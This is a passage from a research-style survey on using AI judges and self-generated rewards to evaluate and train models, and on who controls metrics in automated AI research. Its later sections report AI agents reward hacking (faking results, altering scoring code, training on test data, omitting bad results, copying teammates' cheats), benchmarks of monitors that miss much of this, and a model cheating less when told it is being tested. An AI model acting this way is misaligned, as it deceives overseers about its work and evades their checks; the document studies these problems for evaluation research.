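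3. The researchers show that under the premise, *A′* is also no greater than *b*. It follows that *M* is at least (1 − *b*)/2.
4. Substituting this into the first step gives *r*² ≤ 1 − 1/(2*b*), which is never more than 0.5.

With the judge, each human label is therefore worth at most 2*b* human labels used alone. For a model that is 90% accurate, a team would need about 3,460 human labels to estimate its accuracy to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence. The best possible judge that meets the premise would reduce that number to about 1,920.

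Shared errors lower the limit much further. If the judge is right only where the model is right, and passes all the model's wrong answers, each label combined with the judge's verdicts is worth at most 1.125 labels without them. In the example with 100 yes-or-no questions, each label would be worth only 1.03. Every answer the judge marked wrong in that example was correct, so its verdicts contained almost no useful information.

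In the researchers' experiments, the gain was often well below two. They tested judges on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark where experts choose the better of two responses. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the gain exceeded two only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's confidence instead of its verdict helped, but the gain was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are old, but the theorem applies equally to current ones because it depends only on the judge's accuracy relative to the model's.

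The theorem concerns estimates of a system's average score, so it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to measure the newest models with older ones and only a handful of labels. It also applies to human judges, such as crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model they grade. It does not limit how useful a judge can be for choosing between outputs or for explaining to an optimiser what went wrong.

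### When checking is easier than answering

If the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model, the limit of two rises to 2/ε, where ε is the ratio of the judge's mistakes to the model's. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes could make each label worth up to 20 labels. But a judge can fall far below this limit. The RubricForge judge was right far more often than the agent succeeded, yet its verdicts were almost worthless for this purpose.

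Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Finding the factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying them to check the answer is easy. A judge can also run code, look up a source or inspect the database that an agent was supposed to change. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys evaluators that reach their verdicts through such explicit checks. Because the evidence comes from outside the judge, a mistaken belief that the judge shares with the agent has less influence on the verdict.

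A reference answer can have a similar effect. How much it saves depends on how far it raises the judge's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies on good and bad outputs. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. A formula from Dorner and colleagues converts balanced accuracy into a range for what each label is worth. The table applies the formula to three invented values, assuming that half of the outputs are good and that unlabelled outputs are unlimited.

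| Balanced accuracy | What each label is worth |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.1 to 1.4 labels |
| 0.85 | 2.0 to 3.3 labels |
| 0.95 | 5.3 to 10 labels |

References also take human work, but each one can be used to grade every later system on the same question, whereas a human verdict applies to only one output. For questions with a settled answer, writing references may therefore be a better use of experts' time than grading outputs.

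*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) finds that judges become unreliable when the reference answer contradicts what they learned in training. A judge that shares a false belief with the model it evaluates can therefore accept the model's wrong answer even when the correct one is in the prompt.

Incomplete references cause judges to under-credit answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, judges that used references wrongly passed 5 of 624 answers but wrongly failed 66, mostly because the references left out acceptable answers. Judges also scored 26 answers that a dataset's references marked as wrong but human annotators found correct. When the judges saw only the references, their average scores were about 0.3 out of 1. The averages rose to between 0.65 and 0.78 when the judges saw independently retrieved facts instead.

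## Can a metric be built with no outside labels?

Reference answers, human grades and retrieved facts give an evaluator information that the system it scores may lack. Some researchers have tried to do without them by using the system's own outputs as the standard. The system can grade its own answers, reward answers that agree with one another, or treat its newer answers as better than its older ones.

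### A model as its own judge

Self-Rewarding Language Models, a method from 2024, is the best-known early attempt. A model writes several answers to a request, then scores them itself by following written instructions. Training makes the high-scoring answers more likely, and the updated model repeats the process. *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the judging instructions never change. A successor called Meta-Rewarding also has the model judge its own judgements, but its criteria stay in the model's weights, where nobody can read them.

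A judge tends to accept false claims that it would also make, so this training can reinforce a model's errors. For this reason, researchers later looked for a signal that doesn't depend on the model's rating of a single answer.

### Agreement and confidence

If a question has a short final answer, a program can check whether several answers match without judging whether they are correct. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used this check to train a mathematics model.

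1. The model answers each of 16 questions 32 times.
2. For each question, a program finds the most common final answer.
3. Every answer that matches it earns a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the updated model moves on to new questions.

Suppose the model gets each question in the easier half right 60% of the time. On each question in the harder half, it is right 30% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. With enough votes, the most common answer always wins, so training rewards the right answer to the easier questions and that wrong answer to the harder ones. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded answer, so that odds of 3 to 2 become 3 to 1.

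| Round | Right on easier questions | Right on harder questions | Overall accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 45% | 55% |
| 1 | 75% | 20% | 48% | 71% |
| 2 | 86% | 12% | 49% | 83% |
| 5 | 98% | 2% | 50% | 97% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The model becomes certain about both kinds of question. Its reward nearly doubles, but its accuracy rises by only 5 points, to the level the original model would have reached by taking a majority vote. Each easier question eventually gains 40 points and each harder one loses 30, so accuracy would fall if fewer than 43% of the questions were easier ones. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, in general, rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

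Before training, the votes contain some information about accuracy. If a question has one right answer, a model can't be right more often than it gives its most common answer. In the example, this limits the original model's accuracy to 55%. After training, the limit rises to 100%, so the votes no longer limit the model's accuracy.

Confidence rewards don't need repeated answers or a short final answer. One version rewards the model for low entropy, a measure of how uncertain it is about each next word:

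r = −(1/T) Σₜ Hₜ, where Hₜ = −Σ p log p.

Here T is the number of words in the answer, and p is the probability the model gives to each possible next word. If two words are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. If one has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, it is 0.33, so the model scores higher when it puts most of the probability on one word. The formula does not take into account whether the chosen word is correct.

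*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that voting and confidence rewards both strengthen the preferences a model already has. Strengthening them helps when the model's confident answers tend to be right and fails badly when they don't.

### Why the improvement can collapse

Shafayat's team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of math problems and tested it on separate competition problems. At its best, the self-trained model scored about twice as well as the original. When trained on two of the sets, it matched a model trained on the correct answers.

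The third collection, DAPO, has 17,398 problems and is harder. The self-trained model improved as fast as the one trained on correct answers for about 400 to 600 steps, then got much worse while the other model kept improving. At its peak, the self-trained model reached about 75% of the other model's final performance.

The reward suddenly rose as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This earns the maximum reward because every vote is unanimous. The worked example can't produce this failure because it treats each question separately, whereas a real model can learn to give the same answer to all of them. Double Ratchet's metric collapsed in a similar way without the safeguards that tied it to labelled examples.

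*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller model that, after 846 training steps, received full reward for answering 0 to two problems. In one, it correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derived the right formula for the speed of a wheel before answering 0.

Collapse is less likely when a model trains on a small set of questions. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on the 30 problems of a single competition, it settled on one answer to nearly every problem, but its accuracy did not collapse. They suggest that the model has nothing more to learn from the reward once the votes are unanimous. A study by He and colleagues found that small datasets prevented collapse even when all the model's initial preferences were wrong. In longer training, every voting and confidence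 method they tested improved and then declined. The timing of the decline depended more on the model's initial preferences than on engineering choices.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies on DAPO:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could find by setting aside 1% of the problems with correct answers.
- They recorded the original model's majority answers once and trained on those. Training became much more stable, with similar performance.
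- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. Performance came close to that of training on correct answers to the full collection, and the decline came much later.

Recording the votes in advance needs no labels, and neither does choosing easy problems by how strongly the original model's answers agree. However, recorded votes are a fixed proxy, so recording them works by keeping the standard from changing with the model.

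*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys later safeguards. One intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes, before a wrong majority becomes entrenched. The survey notes that even with such safeguards, the reward depends on the model's own answers, and consensus gives no independent guarantee that they are correct.

He and colleagues also tried rewarding a model based on its own checks of its answers, on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one. Performance kept improving without the usual collapse, though they call this evidence preliminary.

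### Rubrics trained on newer and older answers

Many tasks have no short final answer to vote on. EvoLM, a system built by Li and colleagues, instead relies on the assumption that a model's answers improve during training. One model, Qwen3-8B, writes both the answers and the rubrics for grading them. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, applies the rubrics and stays fixed during training. Training switches between two phases every 50 steps.

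1. In the answer phase, the model writes a rubric for each question and eight answers to it. The small judge scores the answers against the rubric, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.
2. In the rubric phase, the system pairs a current answer with one from 20 to 100 training steps earlier and treats the current one as better. The model writes several rubrics, and training favours those that lead the judge to give the current answer the bigger lead.

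The reward for a rubric is

R = 0.7 × (score of current answer − score of earlier answer) + 0.3 × F,

where F is 1 if the rubric has the required format and 0 otherwise. If the judge gives the current answer 0.8 and the earlier one 0.5, a properly formatted rubric earns 0.51.

EvoLM's weak point is its assumption that newer answers are better. If training makes the answers worse, the system will label the worse answer in each pair as the better one and train the rubrics to reward worse answers. The training signal could not reveal this, so the evidence that EvoLM works has to come from outside tests.

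The rubrics did change a great deal over 1,000 steps, in ways that depended on the instructions for writing them.

| Run | Step | Criteria per rubric | Characters per criterion | Criteria that are only short labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main instructions | 100 | 3.7 | 59 | 23.5% |
| Main instructions | 1,000 | 3.0 | 112 | 0.3% |
| Alternative instructions | 100 | 4.9 | 62 | 13.0% |
| Alternative instructions | 1,000 | 11.4 | 73 | 5.2% |

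In the main run, the rubrics stayed short but became more specific. For a writing task, the untrained model listed the criterion "Keyword Frequency". The trained model wrote that each paragraph must contain the keyword "innovation" at least twice and avoid two forbidden words, which a small judge can check more easily. The rubrics probably stayed short because the main instructions asked for two to five criteria. With the alternative instructions, the number of criteria more than doubled, mostly between steps 700 and 900.

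Another example concerns the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. The trained rubric gives 80% of the marks for the correct answer, 144. Li and colleagues already recommend this strategy for such questions in their instructions, where they suggest the criterion "the answer is equivalent to XXX" and a weight such as 0.8, yet they describe it as one the model discovered.

This strategy also brings back the problem with majority voting. The same model supplies both the rubric's answer and the answers to be graded, so if it makes the same mistake in both, the wrong answer earns most of the marks.

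### What outside tests of EvoLM showed

Li's team trained Qwen3-8B with several kinds of reward and compared the results on 12 benchmarks. EvoLM had the highest average, at 69.3%. Rubrics from the untrained Qwen3-8B led to an average of 67.5%, and rubrics from GPT-4.1 led to 66.7%. A conventional reward model led to the lowest average, 59.7%, even though it identified the better answer far more often than EvoLM's rubrics did on RewardBench 2, a test of evaluators (86.4% against 46.0%).

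EvoLM's lead over the untrained rubrics came entirely from two coding benchmarks. On the other ten, EvoLM averaged 67.7% and the untrained rubrics averaged 67.8%. Scores on one of the coding benchmarks, HumanEval+, were also unstable, ranging from 71.9% to 88.8% when the researchers varied the instructions and the reward.

It is also unclear whether better rubrics caused the improvement. When the researchers dropped the format reward and rewarded rubrics only for ranking the pair correctly, the share of rubrics in the required format fell to 23% by the end of training. The resulting model still averaged 69.5%, slightly more than in the main run. The comparison also leaves out Qwen3-8B's score before training, so it doesn't show how much any of these methods improved the model.

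A test on health and research questions gives better evidence about the rubrics, because the rubric training included no such tasks. The small judge ranked pairs of answers using different rubrics, and the researchers compared its rankings with those GPT-4.1 produced from expert-written rubrics. The rankings matched on 58.4% of health pairs and 59.3% of research pairs when the judge used EvoLM's rubrics, and on 52.5% and 51.0% when it used GPT-4.1's. EvoLM's rubrics therefore transferred to new subjects, but agreement was still closer to the 50% expected by chance than to 100%.

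### When a rubric becomes easier

EvoLM rewards rubrics for distinguishing between answers. A system that instead rewarded rubrics for giving its current answers high scores could raise those scores by dropping the criteria that answers fail. Suppose a medical rubric gives half its marks for clear writing, which every answer achieves, and half for warning about drug interactions, which 40% of answers do. The average score is 70%. Deleting the drug-interaction criterion would raise it to 100% without changing any answers.

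*DecoEvo* describes a way to prevent this. The system evolves written instructions for answering questions and for writing rubrics, while the model's weights stay fixed. It uses two audits to decide whether to change the rubric instructions.

In the coverage audit, an auditor sees the question and the rubric, but no answers or scores, and points out requirements that the rubric omits or leaves unclear.

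The near-tie audit looks for differences in quality that the rubric misses. The system generates several answers to a question and selects pairs with almost equal scores. The auditor first picks the better answer in each pair without seeing the rubric or the scores. It then reads the rubric and explains why the rubric failed to separate the two.

A language model turns these findings into new rubric instructions. The system keeps them only if, on a separate set of questions, they clearly improve at least one of the two audit results without making the other materially worse. The average score of the current answers does not affect this decision.

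The researchers compared this with a version that proposed changes in the same way but kept those that raised the average score. They tested three models on five benchmarks. In 13 of the 15 cases, the score-driven version did worse than a system whose rubric instructions never changed. The version with audits did best in all 15, beating the unchanging instructions by an average of 2.8% to 5.0%, depending on the model.

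On HealthBench with GPT-4o, the score-driven version scored 89.1 out of 100 on its own rubrics at the end of training, although its official score had peaked and then fallen. In the final test it scored 40.3, compared with 40.9 for unoptimised GPT-4o and 45.3 for the version with audits. Its rubrics covered only 32.1% of the criteria in the benchmark's rubrics, compared with 51.4% for the audited rubrics and 37.8% for those from the unchanging instructions.

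Both evolving versions used about the same amount of computation, so the comparison is strong evidence that the rule for accepting new rubrics matters. However, the same model wrote the answers and rubrics and did the auditing. If it has no information about a drug interaction, neither audit is likely to reveal that the interaction was left out.

### Evidence from the task

Two systems from late 2026 also look at what happened during a task. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents RuHarness, which improves an agent's harness, meaning the instructions, tools, memory and other software around its model.

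RuHarness drafts criteria from the agent's failed runs. A judge that can't see whether a run succeeded then marks each criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable. The system compares these marks with the real outcomes and ranks the criteria partly by how well they separate failed runs from successful ones. The top ten guide the next changes to the harness. RuHarness keeps a change only if it raises the score on separate validation tasks by more than 5 percentage points.

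With one model, RuHarness raised the agent's average on unseen tasks in five domains from 44.2% to 53.7%. The average reached 45.8% without any rubric and 44.4% with the initial rubric frozen. Chen and colleagues argue that the frozen rubric kept directing changes at problems the agent had already solved. But the frozen rubric beat having no rubric in three of the five domains, and its average was lower because of large losses in knowledge work and coding. RuHarness is good evidence for updating a rubric, but it needs labels because it uses correct outcomes to rank the rubric's criteria and select changes.

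Lin and colleagues built Verify by Doing, which uses no benchmark scores until the agent has chosen its final output. Its evaluator inspects the agent's work with tools. In one task, the agent had to prepare a budget workbook. The evaluator at first checked only labels and headers, which could be correct even if the figures were wrong. An updated version read the cells so that the totals could be recalculated.

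Within each task, the system can revise both the agent and the evaluator. A revised evaluator replaces the current one only if a fixed reviewer ranks its report above the current evaluator's, regardless of which report is shown first. A revised agent replaces the current one only if its own new attempt wins the comparison. The system can therefore choose an earlier output as its answer without crediting the latest revision for it.

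A single attempt passed 22.3% of AutomationBench's office tasks. Using the initial evaluator to choose the best of six attempts raised this to 31.2%. The full system reached 37.0%, ahead of the label-free version of the Red Queen system but behind the search that used the benchmark's scores. More than half of the full system's gain over a single attempt therefore came from choosing among several attempts with the initial evaluator.

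Lin's team had the initial and final evaluators choose from the same six attempts at each task, so better agents can't explain the difference in their results. The attempts the final evaluator chose passed 4.6 percentage points more often. Among these systems, this is the clearest sign that an evaluator can improve without labels for the task.

Letting the evaluator inspect more than the record of what the agent had done also helped. Without this, the full system's pass rate fell from 37.0% to 34.3%. Freezing the evaluator instead lowered it to 35.4%. The evaluator could still misread what it found. In a finance task, it treated a file's timestamp as a business date and chose an output that failed. The agent, evaluator and reviewer all used the same model, so they could share such mistakes.

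### Where outside information enters

All these systems use information from outside, even when no person labels an output during training.

| System | Signal that guides it | Outside information |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Agreement among answers | A model already trained on mathematics; questions with short answers; in one version, correct answers to decide when to stop |
| EvoLM | Newer answers count as better | Two pretrained models; human-written rubric instructions; a curated collection of requests |
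| *DecoEvo* | Two audits by the same model | The model's pretrained judgement; public task descriptions and evaluation instructions; a pilot set for choosing settings |
| RuHarness | Criteria linked to failed runs | Correct outcomes, which rank criteria and select changes |
| Verify by Doing | Inspection of files and application records | The model's pretrained judgement; the task environment; fixed instructions for editing and reviewing |

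Benchmarks can influence a metric even if their labels never enter training. Li and colleagues compared alternatives for six features of EvoLM, such as the size of the judge and the age of the earlier answers. In five of the six comparisons, the setting in their main run had the best or joint best average on the same 12 benchmarks used for the main results. If they chose the settings by these averages, the benchmarks' labels influenced the metric's design.

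The coverage audit in *DecoEvo* uses outside information from public task descriptions, but giving these descriptions to a fixed rubric writer improved HealthBench scores by only 0.4 to 0.7 points. The model's pretrained judgement is also outside information, and it probably contributes much more because it determines which answer is better in a near-tie.

None of these systems comes close to having a metric with no outside source. Such a metric would have to use a model that had learned nothing from human writing or judgements. Nobody could write the model's instructions or tune its settings on a benchmark, and the model could not observe the results of its actions.

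A metric built with no outside labels would have no reliable connection to correctness. Suppose a model answers 7 to a question nine times and 8 once. A metric computed from only those ten answers must give them the same scores whether the right answer is 7 or 8. For the metric to favour the right one, there must be some reason to expect that the model's common answers are correct, and that reason has to come from the model's training, the task environment or people.

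A less strict standard requires only that a metric use no labels for the task at hand. It allows pretrained models, written instructions and observations of the environment, but forbids using correct outcomes for the task to fit the metric, choose its settings or decide when to stop training. RuHarness doesn't meet this standard, and neither does majority voting when correct answers determine the stopping point. Majority voting with prerecorded answers can meet it if nobody uses test results to tune the training. Verify by Doing can meet it on the same condition, with the advantage that its evaluator can discover facts the agent did not report.

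## Who should control the metric when AI systems do the research?

AI agents can now propose an experiment, write the code, run it and report the result. An evaluator then decides whether the experiment counts as progress, which affects what the agents try next. Whoever controls the evaluator therefore steers the research. In some systems people set a formula in advance, in others a trained model reviews and scores the work, and a few let agents design the benchmark.

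### A formula fixed by people

A standard language model uses all the earlier words to produce each new one, which is slow for long texts. Linear attention instead keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier words, which takes less computation but can lose details. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) used a team of 16 AI agents to search for a better design. All 16 ran on GPT-6 Astra, but each had a written profile for a different field, such as Bayesian filtering or dynamical systems, and kept its own notes. In each of 80 rounds, one agent proposed a design and AI reviewers checked it. If it passed, another agent wrote the code and the system trained a small language model from scratch.

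People chose the utility that scored each design x:

U(x) = ⅓ × [(L₀ − Lₓ)/s_L + (Qₓ − Q₀)/s_Q + (Rₓ − R₀)/s_R].

L is the model's error in predicting the next word, Q is its accuracy on common-sense questions, and R is its success at retrieving a fact hidden in a longer text. The subscript 0 marks the existing design, Gated DeltaNet-2. The three scales s put the gains into comparable units. Liu's team set them based on the variation in preliminary experiments and then kept them fixed.

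The utility also influenced which agent worked next. An agent earned a reward of

r = max(0, U(x) − U(best design so far)),

and after every agent had had one turn, the system picked the agent with the highest value of

average reward + c × √(log N / n).

Here n is the number of rounds that agent has completed, N is the total for the team, and recent rounds count for more. The first term favours agents whose designs have raised the utility, and the second favours those that have had few turns. An agent got no credit for improving the model in a way that U doesn't measure.

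The best design had a utility of 1.04. Liu and colleagues then gave it a fuller evaluation than the one the search had used.

| Measure | Existing design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense, in the search | 44.48% | 44.63% |
| Common sense, full evaluation | 43.60% | 43.29% |
| Retrieval, in the search | 28.91% | 50.00% |
| Retrieval, full evaluation | 25.79% | 29.76% |

The gain in retrieval shrank from 21 points to 4, and the tiny gain in common sense became a small loss. To save time, the search had tested retrieval on fewer examples and had given the model the correct earlier words of each answer instead of making it write the whole answer.

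The design was still a real improvement. In a model almost nine times as large, it beat the existing design in every category, including retrieval from real documents, which the search had never tested. It scored 33.41% on that retrieval, compared with 32.52% for Gated DeltaNet-2 and 33.17% for an older design.

### What the formula leaves out

An average can hide losses on individual measures. If a design gains three units on retrieval and loses half a unit on each of the other two measures, its utility is 0.67, so it counts as progress. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by showing the agents all three measures as well as the average. One revision improved language modelling but weakened common sense and retrieval. Another agent identified the trade-off and reversed the order in which the model updates its two memories, which produced the winning design.

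The formula leaves out training speed, which Liu's team handled with a separate rule that rejected any design at least 1.2 times as slow as the existing one. Neither the formula nor the rule covers how fast the finished model generates text, how well it codes or whether it works in languages other than English.

To see how much the choice of goal matters, they ran a second search that rewarded only language modelling. Its best design predicted words much better on one dataset, LAMBADA, with a perplexity of 46.40 compared with 52.33 for the main search's design (lower is better). But it was 3 points worse at retrieval and 1 point worse at common sense. It was also worse on WikiText, the other dataset it had been rewarded for, and each goal had only one search, so chance probably explains some of the differences.

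These results support keeping a fixed formula, with more than one measure and a fuller test at the end. They also show that people can leave things out of a formula as easily as a machine can. The researchers warn that agents may raise the metrics without improving broader capabilities.

### Reviewers tested against human decisions

Such a formula is much harder to write for a whole research paper, so systems that automate research from the idea to the manuscript often use a learned reviewer. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes an early one, in which GPT-4o revised its assessment of a paper five times and combined five reviews. On 500 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR in 2022, the reviewer matched 70% of the conference's decisions.

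The usual human comparison comes from another conference, NeurIPS, which in 2021 sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *The AI Scientist* puts the committees' agreement at 73%, while *APRES* (2026) cites 23% disagreement, which implies 77% agreement. Neither figure is impressive, because the conference accepted 24.5% of papers, according to *GUIDE* (2025), and a reviewer that rejected everything would have agreed with about 75% of the decisions.

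Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the accuracy on accepted papers with the accuracy on rejected papers, so a reviewer that rejects everything scores 50%. By this measure, the 2024 reviewer scored 65% and the human committees 66%.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) tests a newer version of the automated reviewer on papers from before and after the language model's knowledge cutoff, with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. On the older papers, the reviewer was right 69.1% of the time and people were right 66.0% of the time. On the newer papers, which the model could not have seen in training, the figures were 66.0% and 66.3%. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the automated reviewer seems to predict conference decisions about as well as a second committee.

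That is a low bar for deciding which research counts as progress. The second committee at NeurIPS rejected 52% of the papers that the first accepted, and accepted 17% of those that the first rejected. Suppose agents write 100 papers and a committee would accept 10 of them. A reviewer with the same error rates would pass about 5 of those 10 and 15 of the other 90, so the committee would reject three-quarters of the papers the reviewer passed.

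The result also depends on which model the reviewer uses. *GUIDE* tested the AI Scientist's review procedure on papers from ICLR 2025. The procedure matched only 40.7% of decisions with DeepSeek-R1 and 42.7% with QwQ-32B, and with GPT-4o-mini it tended to reject every paper. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), a newer reviewer matched 76.2% of decisions with one model and 67.2% with another.

*AppliedScientist* uses its reviewer to tell an AI scientist how to revise a paper and to score the revisions, which risks over-optimising for that reviewer's scores. As a check, a second reviewer that did not guide the revisions scored some of the saved versions. However, Iacob and colleagues showed with their co-evolved paper reviewers that AI reviewers can disagree widely about AI-written papers, so a second AI reviewer's score can't establish whether a paper improved.

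Predicting a decision is also different from writing a useful review. CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study* calls agreement on acceptance a shallow proxy and instead had 45 scientists judge whether each criticism of a paper was correct, significant and supported by evidence. A reviewer built on GPT-5.2 scored above the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. But AI reviewers repeated one another's points more often than people did (21% against 3%), so adding more AI reviewers brings in fewer new criticisms than adding more human ones.

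### Predicting which ideas will work

A reviewer can also learn from results instead of opinions. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) presents a system that reads two research ideas, such as two methods for the same problem, and predicts which will score higher on a set of benchmarks. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, let it search for related papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs published after the model's cutoff. On ideas about language processing, it chose correctly 64.4% of the time and beat 25 recruited experts by a large margin.

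A year later, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reported 77.1% accuracy with a much smaller model, Qwen3. The two systems were tested on different pairs, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure progress. The second result does suggest that a team can train a useful predictor with little compute.

For comparison, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found that, across 26,731 submissions, two sets of human reviewers agreed 61.0% of the time about which of two papers was better. The reviewers were judging quality, while the predictors forecast benchmark scores, which are more definite and probably easier to learn.

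Such a predictor could help a research team decide which experiments to run first, because a wrong guess wastes only some computing time and the experiment still shows whether the idea works. Using the prediction as the final score would be riskier. The training examples come from published papers, so they include few ideas that failed completely, and the predictor learns from them to favor whatever existing benchmarks measure. It would therefore give a low score to a new idea whose strengths those benchmarks miss.

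### Tampering with a metric, exploiting it and choosing it

Agents can raise a score without doing the work, whether people or machines designed the metric. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) call it reward hacking when an agent earns its reward by subverting the measurement. Their examples include faking results, altering the scoring code, training on test data and leaving out unfavourable results.

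An agent that changes the scoring code or fakes the results is tampering with its metric. Developers can prevent much of this by running the scoring somewhere the agent can't reach, as Wahi did by taking away file access.

Access controls don't stop an agent from exploiting a flaw in the metric itself. Someone has to notice that the score no longer reflects the goal and then fix the metric, which can take expertise. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, needed the contest's human maintainer to distinguish brittle gains from legitimate ones.

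An agent asked to choose the metric may break no rule by picking an easy one. The problem then lies in how people assigned the job, and searching the agent's records for cheating would find nothing.

### How well can AI monitors catch cheating?

Li and colleagues built HackBench to test whether language models can find reward hacking in the records of AI research agents. It contains 169 runs on 13 machine learning tasks. In 41 of them, an agent cheated without anyone asking it to. For the other 128, the researchers had a model insert cheating into a record and edit the later output to match. Two other models checked these insertions, and people decided the cases where the models disagreed.

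The monitor has to name the exact commands that constitute the cheating. Half of the runs contain at least 264 commands, and the typical run has only one offending command. Li and colleagues score each answer by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of flagged commands that are offending, and recall is the share of offending commands that the monitor flags. If a monitor flags four commands and catches two of the three offending ones, its precision is 50%, its recall is 67% and its F1 is 57.

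| Monitor | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.88 | 72.64 | 69.68 |
| Muse Wonder | 61.47 | 64.98 | 67.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.99 | 68.55 | 54.84 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.66 | 54.10 | 56.55 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.33 | 32.96 | 37.40 |

Even the best monitor missed more than a quarter of the offending commands in an average run. A team that only needs to know whether to distrust a result may do better than these scores suggest, because a monitor can detect cheating without finding every command. But every run in HackBench contains cheating, so the benchmark can't measure how often a monitor would flag a run that has none. GPT-5.6 Sol also did the first screening for natural cases, so the collection leaves out any it missed.

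Cheating is easier to spot in short tasks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that an LLM judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases in programming problems, and that adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

Another approach is to check an agent's scores instead of its commands. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants a shortcut in a task's public data but not in its held-out data. If an agent's gain on the public data disappears on the held-out data, it probably used the shortcut. This wouldn't catch a shortcut that works on both, such as a general weakness in the metric.

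Catching a cheat may also come too late if other agents have already seen it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could read their teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also carried the habit over to new problems, where 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

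This is a concern for research teams like the one that worked on linear attention, whose agents all read a shared record of proposals and results. Agents use that record to learn from failed experiments, which they couldn't do if every rejected result were hidden. Removing only the cheats would preserve more of what agents can learn from, but a monitor would have to find the cheats first.

### Do the newest models cheat less?

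In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published results suggesting that some AI agents cheat far less than others. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates for a wider range of models than the tracker's front page does.

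| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates. Newer models also cheated less than older ones from the same company. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models had rates of 8.0% to 19.5%, well below Gemini 3.8 Flash. Only five months earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute had caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

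The margins of error are wide. The true rate for Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan funds the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its scenarios are ordinary tasks, so the rates may not apply to research that runs for days and depends on a single score.

A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and chose the line that seemed most likely to have an effect. But on peralice's own tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although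 Gray Swan gave them the same low rate. A low rate on one test is therefore weak evidence about how an agent will treat a different metric.

### Should agents propose metrics for others to approve?

Even an honest agent may be bad at deciding what to measure. Li and colleagues studied this with AutoBenchmark, in which an agent designs a benchmark for other research agents. The agent, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, chose what to measure, wrote ten tasks and supplied the solutions and grading criteria. Muse Spark and another model then attempted the tasks, and LLM judges checked whether the benchmark was valid, correct, feasible and useful. The agent had ten rounds to make the benchmark harder without failing these checks.

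Li and colleagues varied how much direction people gave at the start. They then tested the best version of each benchmark on Claude Opus 5, which had played no part in building it.

| Subject of the benchmark | Human direction | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own choice | None | 98.0 |
| Whether a reply answers a reviewer's criticism | One sentence | 83.1 |
| Whether a reply answers a reviewer's criticism | Detailed plan and chosen sources | 65.9 |
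| Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | One sentence | 90.7 |
| Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | Detailed plan and chosen sources | 84.4 |

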